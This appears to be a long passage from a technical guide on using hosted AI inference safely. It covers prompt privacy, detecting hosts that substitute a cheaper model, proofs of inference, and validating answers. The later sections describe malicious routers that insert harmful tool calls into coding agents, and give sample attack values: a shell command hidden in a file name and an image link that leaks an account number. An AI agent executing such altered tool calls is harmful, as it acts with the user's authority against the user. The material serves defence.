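One recommended defense is to keep separate caches for customers who don't trust one another. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) does this by mixing a secret value tied to each customer's login into the labels of the cache entries, so the same text gets different labels for different customers. The service then has to repeat work it could have reused. According to *CachePrune* (2026), fully separate caches make reuse far less common, take up more memory and cancel much of the speed that caching provides. A less wasteful option is to share the entries for a program's public instructions and separate everything after them. Sun and colleagues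 estimate that this raises costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

### What the host sees around protected hardware

The host can't read an enclave's encrypted memory, but it may be able to see which parts of it a program uses. The TDXRay attack reconstructs prompts this way by watching the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table, so the locations it reads depend on the prompt. *OTRO* (2026) defends against the attack by hiding these locations with oblivious RAM, which keeps rearranging stored data so that the pattern of reads reveals nothing useful. This made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, although tokenizing normally accounts for only about 7% of the wait for the first token.

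Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the host performs the same steps whatever values the ciphertexts contain. The ciphertexts also have a fixed size, so they don't reveal the length of each token. The host can still count the tokens if it streams the answer.

### Identity, timing and web searches

Protecting the prompt doesn't hide who sent it. The access key identifies an account, the account is linked to a payment card or a company invoice, and the connection shows the firm's network address. If the firm sends hundreds of requests the evening before a publicly listed hearing, an observer can also guess from the timing which case they concern.

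Tools can expose the text itself. To find out whether Northmoor Bank accepts instalments, the model might search the web for "Northmoor Bank repayment plan after heart surgery". The search company has to read that query to answer it, so the enclave no longer protects those words. The company may also keep what it receives, as one search service did in Dragos's tests. Any website that the tool opens receives some information too.

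The firm should run such tools through its own gateway, which can put stand-ins into a query, remove the medical detail, or refuse to send the query. For statutes and court rules, it can search a local copy. When checking the answer, the gateway also has to look for links that would carry data out.

### The price of padding

Suppose the model streams a 500-token answer averaging 4.5 bytes per token, or 2,250 bytes of text. The table covers the text and padding but not packet headers.

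| Delivery | Messages | Total bytes | Extra bytes | What a network observer still sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, no padding | 500 | 2,250 | 0 | Length and timing of every token |
| Random padding of 0 to 48 bytes | 500 | About 14,250 | About 12,000 | Blurred lengths, exact timing |
| Every message padded to 1,024 bytes | 500 | 512,000 | 509,750 | Number and timing of messages |
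| 20 tokens per message, padded to 1,024 bytes | 25 | 25,600 | 23,350 | Approximate answer length, coarse timing |
| Whole answer at once, padded to 4,096 bytes | 1 | 4,096 | 1,846 | Total waiting time |

Wei and colleagues padded to 1,024 bytes because speculative decoding can produce many tokens in one pass. This made their attack no better than guessing, but it multiplied the text's size by about 230. One customer would hardly notice, since a padded answer of 512,000 bytes takes about 0.04 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. But a host that serves a million such answers a day would send 512 GB instead of 2.25 GB.

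Measures with less overhead work less well. After the two attacks became known, Cloudflare and then OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length filler to streamed tokens. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, this lowered the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think the filler probably makes their attack impractical for now. Sending five tokens at a time lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8% on that model, though it removed most of the risk on most others. Dummy packets lowered the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding protects AI agents less, because their pattern of calls also reveals their task. With all size information removed, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier still recognised the agents' task 54% to 59% of the time.

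When the lawyer needs a single letter drafted, the simplest remedy is to turn off streaming, which many services allow. At 100 tokens per second, the lawyer waits five seconds and then sees the whole 500-token draft. An observer can still roughly estimate the answer's length from the wait, unless the service releases answers only at fixed times, such as every ten seconds. Requests need padding too, because Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier identified the kind of request 52% of the time from request size alone.

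### Relays and unlinkable payment

A relay can separate the firm's identity from its request. With a standard called Oblivious HTTP, the gateway encrypts the request for the inference service and sends it through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the firm's address but can't read the request, while the service can read the request but receives only the relay's address. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses such a relay, according to *OpenPcc*. An attacker has to compromise both the relay and the service to link the firm to its request, but the separation also fails if the two companies share their records. The relay also adds a network hop and another company to pay.

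The relay achieves little if the request contains the firm's usual access key. An unlinkable payment token solves this by proving that someone has paid without showing who. It relies on blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway picks a token, 5, and disguises it with a secret number, 2 | 5 × 2³ | 7 |
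| The firm pays, and the provider signs the disguised token with its secret exponent, 7 | 7⁷ | 28 |
| The gateway removes the disguise | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| The gateway later spends the token, and the provider checks the signature with its public exponent, 3 | 14³ | 5 |

The provider signed 7 and returned 28, so it doesn't recognise 5 and 14 when they arrive through the relay. It keeps a list of spent tokens to stop anyone from using one twice. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

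Anyone holding these tokens can spend them, and they don't identify the customer, so a thief can use them and the provider can't easily ban a customer who misuses the service. The firm should buy tokens well in advance and in standard amounts, because a request sent seconds after a purchase is easy to match to it. It also needs plenty of other customers using the same relay at the same time, because if it is the only one, the provider can guess who sent the request.

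## Checking which model produced the answer

A firm can hide its text and its identity and still get an answer from the wrong model. If it pays for a large model to draft Daniel Marsh's letter, the host can use a smaller one and keep the difference. This is called model substitution, and it also covers less obvious savings, such as running an older version, skipping layers, shortening the prompt, or storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation).

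A single answer rarely shows whether the host swapped the model. A small model can also write a decent letter, and the genuine model's wording varies each time because the software picks tokens partly at random. Attested hardware can tie an answer to a fingerprint of the model's weights, but few hosts offer it, and the wrong model has passed attestation before. Other checks need no protected hardware and range from test questions that cost a few cents to mathematical proofs that take far longer to produce than the answer.

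### Substitution in the market

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied unofficial resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then ran an identity test on 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

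Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of medical exam questions right through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the three resellers. The identity test still matched all three resellers' endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers could not establish from outside why the scores were lower. A substituted model can also score about as well as the real one on some tests. One reseller's GPT-4o mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 43% on a hard science test, compared with 45% for the real GPT-4o mini. Qwen fell clearly behind only on competition mathematics, where it scored 3% compared with 14%. A firm should therefore test how well a service does the firm's own kind of work, as well as checking the model's identity.

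Established hosts also differ from one another. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts on OpenRouter that offered the same model. In ten pairs, the two versions differed more than the closest 5% of pairs of different models did. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as proprietary, was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Such results don't prove fraud, because a host may have updated the weights or disclosed that it quantises them.

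### Comparing many answers

A statistical test can compare an endpoint's answers with those from a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service. The checker sends both the same questions many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the checker can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again, repeating this a thousand times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of those from the random splits, the endpoint is probably serving something other than the reference model.

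Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues used, is a comparison of this general kind. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six set-ups where they knew the real models. It missed 19% of substitutions and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 5% of the time. LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to specially written questions, missed 5% and wrongly flagged 3%.

Bruckner found that one-word answers are enough to identify a model. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while the most common answer was 47 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 for Llama 3.3. The full test uses ten tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in each of four languages, making 40 questions in all.

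For each question, the test measures the distance between the reference answers P and the endpoint's answers Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Suppose the reference always returns "heads" and the endpoint returns it half the time. Then H(P) is 0, H(Q) is 1 and H(M), for a 75:25 mixture, is 0.81, so the distance is 0.31. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Averaged over all the questions, it was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between answers from different models.

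The checker rejects an endpoint whose average distance exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more substitutions. The equal error rate is the level at which the two kinds of error are equally common. At 15 answers per question, it falls as follows:

| Questions | One-word answers | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
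| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The 240-answer version costs a few cents at most, but its 7.3% error rate is high when cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints cheat, the test catches about 46 of them and also flags about 69 honest ones. Most of the flagged endpoints are then honest, so a flag justifies investigating the host further but not accusing it.

When the reference came from a different host, the chance that a wrong model looked further from it than the right one fell from 97% to 88%. The test excludes models that always reason before they answer, because their one-word answer does not come directly from the first prediction.

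### Hosts that recognise the test

Bruckner describes three grades of cheating host. An oblivious host substitutes a cheaper model regardless of what customers send. A filtering host watches for known test prompts and sends those to the genuine model. An emulating host tries to make its cheap model reproduce the genuine model's answers.

The test is designed to catch oblivious hosts. Bruckner suggests countering filtering hosts by rewording the questions for every audit, since there are many ways to ask for a random colour, but has not yet tested whether rewording changes the results. Bruckner argues that an emulating host would have to match the genuine model on so many everyday questions that it would gain nothing over running the genuine model.

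A host can filter requests without knowing the exact questions, which weakens this argument. It could send every short request for a one-word answer to the genuine model, which costs almost nothing, and save money by using the cheap model for the long letters.

Auditors can avoid this problem by testing with requests that look like real work. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, and scores each reply by how improbable it is under the claimed model. Honest hosts use different settings, so the method first adjusts for any shift common to all the scores. It then counts the replies that are still highly improbable and compares that count with those from the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits.

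The method needs only the prompt and the reply, so a firm could apply it to its own letters without sending separate tests that the host might recognise. But the checker has to run the claimed model locally, so the method can't be used with closed models.

A provider can cooperate with an outside auditor. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train each model to favour a secret set of words in the reasoning summary that accompanies its answer. An auditor with the key can then check the summary for those words. A host could still use the right model for the summary and another for the answer, so the check covers only the summary unless something else links the answer to it.

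### How many requests to check

Suppose a host fakes a fraction p of its answers at random, and a perfect test reveals whether any given answer is fake. One randomly chosen answer is genuine with probability 1 − p. If the customer checks k answers, all of them are genuine with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one fake is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 5% and k = 60, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks, so catching a host that fakes 1% of its answers takes about 300. The total number of answers hardly matters, so a firm that sends 100,000 requests needs about as many checks as one that sends 10,000.

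The formula assumes that the host can't tell which answers the customer will check. If the host recognises every test, p is zero among the tested answers and no number of checks will catch it.

An imperfect test lowers the chance of catching the host. If the test detects a fake only with probability d, that chance becomes 1 − (1 − dp)ᵏ. It drops from 95% to 91% when d = 80%, and to 78% when d = 50%.

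False alarms do more damage. If the test also flags 5% of genuine answers, an honest host has a 95% chance of getting at least one flag in 60 checks, so the customer can't treat a single flag as proof of cheating and has to count flags instead. An honest host gets three on average, while a host that fakes 5% of its answers gets 5.25 if d = 80%. If the customer complains only at seven or more flags, an honest host has a 3% risk of being falsely accused, but the customer catches the cheating host only 27% of the time.

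*API-TAIL* reports the same difficulty with real models. The table gives the chance of catching a host by sending 200 requests the way an ordinary user would.

| Promised model | Model served instead | 5% faked | 10% faked | 25% faked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
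| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows involve the same older model on different platforms. The way a host runs a model can evidently hide a substitution almost completely.

### Commitments made before the challenge

If the host cooperates, the customer can look for evidence of which model ran by having parts of the computation checked. The host records its intermediate results, such as the activations, and sends a short fingerprint of the record along with the answer. A checker then picks parts of the record at random, the host reveals them, and the checker recomputes them.

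The fingerprint is usually the root of a Merkle tree. The host hashes each piece of the record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To reveal one piece out of a million, the host sends that piece and about 20 hashes, which the checker uses to recalculate the root. Changing any piece afterwards would change the root.

An earlier scheme, SVIP, collected evidence about the activations only after the customer had the answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) explains that this order would let a host serve its customers with a cheap model and run the genuine one only when a checker asked for the evidence.

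Liu's scheme uses a small public network to translate the activations at one layer into a list of features, and requires the host to first commit to the 32 strongest features for each token. The scheme detected all 17 attacks Liu tried, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It added at most 2.1% to the processing time when the host handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% for a single request.

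A host can write the answer with a cheaper model, then process that answer with the genuine model to produce a valid record. In Liu's set-up this took 97% as long as honest service, so the host saved almost no time. The saving could be larger on other systems, because a model can usually process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. The scheme also offers little protection against a host that is willing to pay for all the computation in order to alter an answer.

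*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the host commits to every activation. The checker picks one number in the output and recomputes it from the numbers that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats this until it reaches the input. Following a whole path works better than checking isolated numbers, because the differences between models tend to appear in the late layers. The host's extra work takes milliseconds. In tests that included Llama-2-7B, the method never missed a model that behaved very differently. It doesn't show that the answer is exactly right, and it reveals parts of the model to the checker.

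Any scheme that checks only part of the work can miss invalid work in the rest. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which checks a sample of layers, notes that this is true even when the record is committed. The sampling formula for requests also applies to layers or blocks of computation.

Two hosts can also check each other. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which both run the model and, if they disagree, compare their records at the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference. They then repeat the comparison within that half, so 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one, which the customer recomputes. The protocol requires at least one host to be honest, and the customer has to show the letter to both.

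### Why two honest runs can disagree

Recomputing would be simple if the same model always produced the same numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

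Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in an order that depends on the card, the software and how many requests they are handling together. A different order can change the result slightly, and if two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model selects. The model then continues from a different token, so the rest of the answer may differ as well.

One solution is to keep the hardware, the software and the order of operations the same so that every run gives identical bits. *EigenAI* (2026) takes this approach because it settles disputes by comparing repeated runs, and a single differing bit would make an honest host look dishonest. To do this, most commercial hosts would have to give up some freedom in how they schedule requests.

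The alternative is to allow a tolerance. *IMMACULATE* (2026) makes the host commit to the scores it used to choose each token, then measures how much those scores differ from the full-precision model's. Liu sets the threshold for this difference using honest runs with different number formats and software.

Checking one small step at a time keeps the tolerance narrow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) starts each check from the host's recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one step to the next. None of the 392,928 honest steps tested in two small models fell outside the limits. But the limits must match the software. A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, computes some long sums at lower precision, which pushed 2,268 of 3,024 honest results outside the limits in one test.

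A tolerance also lets a dishonest host cheat to some extent without being caught. When Song tested weights compressed to eight bits, only 3% of the work fell outside the limits if the check compared just the results at the end of each layer, but 68% did if it covered each matrix multiplication. A host can also ignore words that barely affect the result. With a 32,768-token prompt, an ideal cheat could skip 33% to 37% of the computation this way and stay within the tolerance, even in the stricter version of the test.

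### Proving the computation

A customer can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. The matrix in the encrypted example has rows (2, 1, 3), (4, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 5). The customer first picks a secret random number for each row, say 1, 2 and 3, multiplies each row by its number and adds up the columns, which gives (13, 9, 18). The host then says that multiplying the matrix by (2, 5, 1) gives (12, 13, 17).

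| Check | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared list times the input | 13 × 2 + 9 × 5 + 18 × 1 | 89 |
| Secret numbers times the host's result | 1 × 12 + 2 × 13 + 3 × 17 | 89 |

If the host had returned (12, 13, 18), the second line would give 92. With large random numbers, a wrong result almost never passes. The customer does six multiplications instead of nine. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the customer does about 8,000 instead of 17 million.

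*Maverick* (2026) builds on checks of this kind. The customer's machine stores only 3.3 GB to verify Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, and the host does no work beyond the inference. However, the customer's machine has to take part in the computation, and nobody else can check the answer later.

A cryptographic proof removes both restrictions. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, then produces a file for each answer that lets anyone check that the committed weights turned this prompt into this answer. Proof systems work with whole numbers and apply random checks to equations that describe each step. A zero-knowledge proof also adds random masks, so the checker learns nothing about the weights except that they produced this answer from this prompt. Such a proof holds even against a malicious host that controls all its own machines.

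#### NanoZK

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately. Each proof shows that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, and a chain of commitments ensures that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Functions such as softmax have no simple equation in whole numbers, so NanoZK looks up their values in tables of 65,536 entries. The lookups had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text.

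If the customer checks every layer, the host can't substitute, compress or skip anything without breaking the cryptography. But this is hard to scale to large models. The largest complete layer that Wang measured was 128 numbers wide and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. GPT-2's layers are 768 wide and Llama 8B's are 4,096. Wang projects that proving the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, would take about 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 graphics processors. The proofs would total only about 83 KB, but checking them could take six minutes on a single thread.

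#### FlashProve and Sable

Two systems from November 2026 prove answers from much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company has released as open source. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Maverick* (the verification scheme, not the model) reports that, for a single request, proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt took 58.8 seconds and checking the proof took about 21 seconds. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

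By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token. Each proof takes 58.8 seconds, so proving a 500-token letter one token at a time would take about eight hours. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling or detect when the host has cut a reply short.

Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, 41 to 50 times as long as the inference, and cost 6.4 cents. Sable suits open models because it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights.

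Both systems avoid rounding disputes by replacing the model with a whole-number version, which the host must then serve. The firm would therefore get a valid proof about a slightly different model from the one most customers use. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's top choice of token matched the original's at only 86% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

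#### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next, an independent project despite its name, produces proofs about the model the host actually runs, which uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The host answers as usual and records its intermediate results, then commits to that record and proves a random sample of the steps. The sampling formula therefore gives the chance of catching bad work.

The default guarantee is that less than half of the work, measured by the amount of computation, is bad. The proof uses 315 samples, 105 for each of three parts of the computation. If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The chance must be this small because the host derives the samples from its own commitment and can privately retry until they miss the bad work. Guaranteeing that less than 10% is bad would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving effort.

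A host could therefore replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would spoil much more than half, because a step also counts as bad if the work it depends on, up to three stages back, was bad.

| Cheat, tested on Qwen3-0.6B | Bad work, counting each step alone | Bad work, counting what it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Different small model | 82% | 100% |
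| Weights compressed to four bits | 68% | 100% |
| Every other layer skipped | 23% | 97% |
| All but the last 16 tokens ignored | 8% | 100% |

A host could cheat without breaking this rule by wiping the model's intermediate results for the prompt after the first few layers, which makes all later work on the prompt trivial but consistent. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the computation on the prompt while only about 4% of the work counts as bad. The effect on the answers is unknown. Song leaves such "exotic" cheats out of scope, but a malicious host has good reason to try them once the method is public.

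The full procedure has run only on a very small model. For Qwen3-0.6B, a lighter version with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a GPU, after a one-time setup proof of about an hour. That version needs someone other than the host to supply the random seed. Song has not yet proved that the fastest form hides everything it should. Tests on models with 4 and 30 billion parameters used far fewer samples or checked only part of the computation with the weights not hidden.

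Taken together, the 2026 schemes trade the strength of the guarantee against cost and model size:

| Scheme | What a passed check establishes | Largest model tested | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | A record typical of the promised model exists | 9 billion parameters | Up to 2.1% in batches of 32 |
| Anchuri and colleagues | The model did not behave very differently | 7 billion | Milliseconds |
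| FlashProve-Next | Less than half of the work was bad | 0.6 billion for the full procedure | 450 seconds |
| Sable | The whole reply is exact, for a whole-number model | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the inference |
| FlashProve | One token is exact, for a whole-number model | 400 billion | 70 to 95 times the inference |
| NanoZK | Every layer is correct | One layer, 128 wide | 94 seconds for that layer |

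If the model is open, a law firm would do best to check its routine letters by scoring a random sample of its real requests. The proofs suit an occasional decision that somebody may challenge later, when a delay of minutes and a 50-fold overhead are acceptable.

### What a verified answer leaves open

A valid proof ties an answer to a commitment, but the customer still has to know which model the commitment stands for. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment for an open model from its published weights. If the model is closed, the customer learns only that the same weights produced each answer, unless someone trustworthy has inspected them.

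The right model can still give a wrong answer. If it miscounts the 28 days in Daniel Marsh's letter, the proof will still be valid, because the model did produce that answer. The gateway has to catch the mistake by checking the content.

Most of these schemes let the host see the prompt. Wang stresses that NanoZK hides the weights from the checker but not the prompt from the host. An outside auditor who recomputes part of the work may also need to see the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) proposes using methods that hide the prompt to reduce the overhead of verification as well. Hiding prompts helps verification because a host that can't read its customers' requests can't pick out the ones that are tests.

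## Validating the answer before it is used

The local gateway has to check the content of each answer before a program or a person acts on it, even if the customer knows which model produced it. A hostile host is harder to guard against than model errors, because the host can search for a harmful answer that passes the checks.

### Mistakes and deliberate attacks

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and the gateway catches 90% of the wrong ones. Then 0.5% of all answers are both wrong and accepted. But a hostile host that knows the checks can send harmful answers that always pass, so the checks might stop none of its attacks.

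For example, suppose the law firm asks a model to propose a monthly payment for Daniel Marsh and accepts any amount from £100 to £2,000. If the host is honest, errors in the model's estimate of his budget will sometimes make the payment too high and sometimes too low, but a host that wants to favour the bank can return £2,000 every time. The firm should therefore judge a check by the worst answer it lets through, and set the upper limit at what Marsh can afford.

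The host also chooses when to attack. It can answer a thousand routine requests correctly and alter its answer to an important one, so a record of correct answers is weak evidence that the next answer is correct.

### Routers that alter answers

An altered answer is most dangerous when it contains a tool call, an instruction for the customer's program to do something, such as run a command or install software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent runs these calls with the authority of the developer using it.

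Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for *Your Agent Is Mine*. Nine inserted malicious code into tool calls. Another 17 used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. A short trial would have missed some of these routers because they were selective. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one altered calls only after 50 earlier requests, and another targeted sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking the user.

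Nine in 428 is about 2%, but that isn't a rate for well-known services. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about the study, notes that most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and that the study excluded enterprise services.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found less tampering at 20 services that accept ordinary card or PayPal payments. It found no confirmed injected content in 3,332 answers to harmless coding and set-up requests. If the answers were independent, the true rate of detectable injection would be below 0.09% (at 95% confidence). However, the requests contained no secrets and ran no tools, so they would not have triggered a router that tampers only when secrets or tools are present.

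In the same study, four services returned a total of 30 tool calls after the request had explicitly switched tools off, although 24 came from one service and none appeared when the researchers repeated the test. The calls named a harmless dummy tool, and Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the router or something further along the route had caused them. Some services also reported far more input than the customer had sent, in one case 4,416 tokens where the official service counted 36. The count could have been deliberately inflated, or a hidden instruction could have been added to the prompt, which can change an answer without anyone editing it afterwards.

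Coding agents do little to stop an altered tool call. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, inserted 400 malicious tool calls into recorded sessions with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. None of the agents blocked any of them, even in modes meant to restrict or review actions. Only an instruction in the prompt made Claude Code's planning mode read-only, and the agents' built-in reviews went through the same router as the attack. In tests with Claude Code, the injections lowered the agent's completion rate on its real task by only one to seven percentage points, so a user might notice nothing.

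### Six checks on one answer

The security organisation OWASP uses the term "improper output handling" for using a model's output without adequate checks. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives examples such as passing an answer straight to a command line, a web page or a database, and recommends treating the model like any other user.

Suppose the firm wants the bank's demand as a record for its case system. The gateway has already replaced the names, dates and account number, and the host returns this:

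| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Client | Peter Holt |
| Account | 59302148 |
| Sum demanded | £14,800 |
| Deadline | 22 May 2026 |
| File name | `holt.txt; delete-cases` |
| Note | "Ask for instalments", followed by a link to an image |

Three of these values are attacks. The sum should be £18,400. The file name contains a second command after the semicolon, which a command line would run. The image address ends in the account number, and many programs load images automatically, so displaying the note would send that number to whoever runs the image server.

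The gateway should remove links before it restores any real details in the answer. Otherwise, it will write Marsh's real account number into the link's address.

The gateway applies the checks in this order:

1. Limit the size. A record like this needs less than 1 KB, so the gateway can stop reading at 4 KB. Otherwise a host could send text without end until the firm's program ran out of memory.
2. Parse strictly. The gateway accepts one complete record in the agreed format and doesn't try to repair a broken one. It also rejects repeated fields. If a record gave the sum twice, the checking program might read the first value and the case system the second.
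3. Enforce a schema and an allowed list. A schema states which fields may appear and what each may contain, such as eight digits for an account. If the answer can request an action, the gateway compares it with a short list of permitted ones. Anything not on the list fails.
4. Compare the values with local data. The gateway holds the original letter, so it can look up the sum and calculate the deadline.
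5. Escape the text for its destination. Escaping marks special characters as ordinary text, and each destination has different ones. A web page should show a link as plain words. A database should receive the command and the values separately, in what programmers call a parameterised query. To open a file, the program should pass its name directly to the operating system and avoid the command line altogether.
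6. Act with the least authority that suffices. The program that stores the record needs permission to add one draft to Marsh's case. It doesn't need to delete files, send email or reach the internet.

The table shows what each check would do if the earlier ones had let everything through.

| Check | Command in the file name | Image link | Wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Passes | Passes | Passes |
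| Parsing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Schema and allowed list | Fails, because names may contain only letters, digits and a full stop | Fails if notes may not contain links | Passes, because it is a valid sum |
| Local data | Fails if the firm chooses its own file names | Fails, because the letter contains no such link | Fails, because the letter demands £18,400 |
| Escaping | The computer treats it as an odd file name | The lawyer sees text and no image loads | No effect |
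| Least authority | The program can't delete cases | The program can't contact the image server | The error stays in a draft |

The wrong sum is the most dangerous of the three because only the comparison with local data catches it. Even that check would accept the wrong figure if it only required the sum to appear somewhere in the letter and the letter also mentioned an original loan of £14,800. It is safer to copy the sum from the letter locally and never ask the host for it.

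An allowlist can only stop attacks that involve the kinds of things it lists. Fu and colleagues tested a list of approved web domains and software packages. It blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls but could not catch harmful changes that involved neither domains nor packages. They also tested separate models that reviewed each call and were reached without going through the router. These blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. Both methods also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of everything the list blocked and 9% to 53% of what the reviewing models blocked.

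These results are a good reason to rely more on the last check. Limits on authority work even if nobody recognises the attack, provided the customer's own software enforces them. An instruction in the prompt doesn't enforce them, as the disabled tools and the read-only mode showed. If the firm lets a program make payments, it should fix the permitted recipients and the maximum sum in advance, and give each payment a unique number so that a repeated call can't pay twice.

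### Answers that are cheap to check

The gateway could check the record because the firm already held the correct values. Some other tasks have answers that are much easier to check than to find.

| Task | Check | What a hostile host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof-checking program verifies every step | Prove a different statement, unless the customer wrote the statement |
| Instalment plan | Add up the payments and compare each with the limits | Return a valid plan that is worse than necessary |
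| Extracted quotations | Search for each one in the source | Leave out an important passage |
| Computer code | Run tests | Add behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
| Summary | Read the whole source | Slant it or leave something out |
| Legal advice | Ask a lawyer to do the work again | Recommend whatever suits somebody else |

A formal proof is the best case for validation because a program such as Lean can check it line by line. A correct proof is therefore just as good from a hostile host as from an honest one. The customer has to write the theorem statement locally and reject any extra assumptions in the proof.

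Finding an instalment plan is a constraint problem, in which the answer has to satisfy a list of conditions. If Marsh can pay at most £400 a month, the firm can quickly confirm that 46 payments of £400 add up to exactly £18,400. But 92 payments of £200 add up to the same amount and keep him in debt twice as long, so the firm has to include a time limit in the conditions to exclude that plan. A claim that no plan exists is harder to check, because the firm may have to search for one itself.

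Summaries and advice can't be checked as quickly. A person can check the facts that a summary mentions, but they can find out what it omits only by reading the original, which the summary was meant to spare them. Checking the facts isn't enough for advice either, because advice can be accurate in every detail and still favour the wrong side.

#### Matching quotations

A firm can make a summary easier to check by asking for exact quotations and searching for each in the source. This catches invented passages, but it does not catch omissions. Suppose a letter from the bank contains these two sentences:

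> You must pay £18,400 within 28 days. We will accept instalments if you write to us within 14 days.

A hostile host could return only the first sentence. The quotation would still match, but Marsh would miss his chance to pay in instalments. The host could also cut a sentence in half to remove a condition, so the gateway should accept only whole sentences.

The gateway can make omissions easier to find by numbering the sentences and requiring the host to mark each as relevant or irrelevant. Somebody then checks a sample of those marked irrelevant. If the host has hidden one important sentence among 38 marked irrelevant, a random sample of ten has a 26% chance of including it. A local search for dates, sums of money and words such as "must" and "within" would find this sentence with very little computation.

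#### Code that passes its tests

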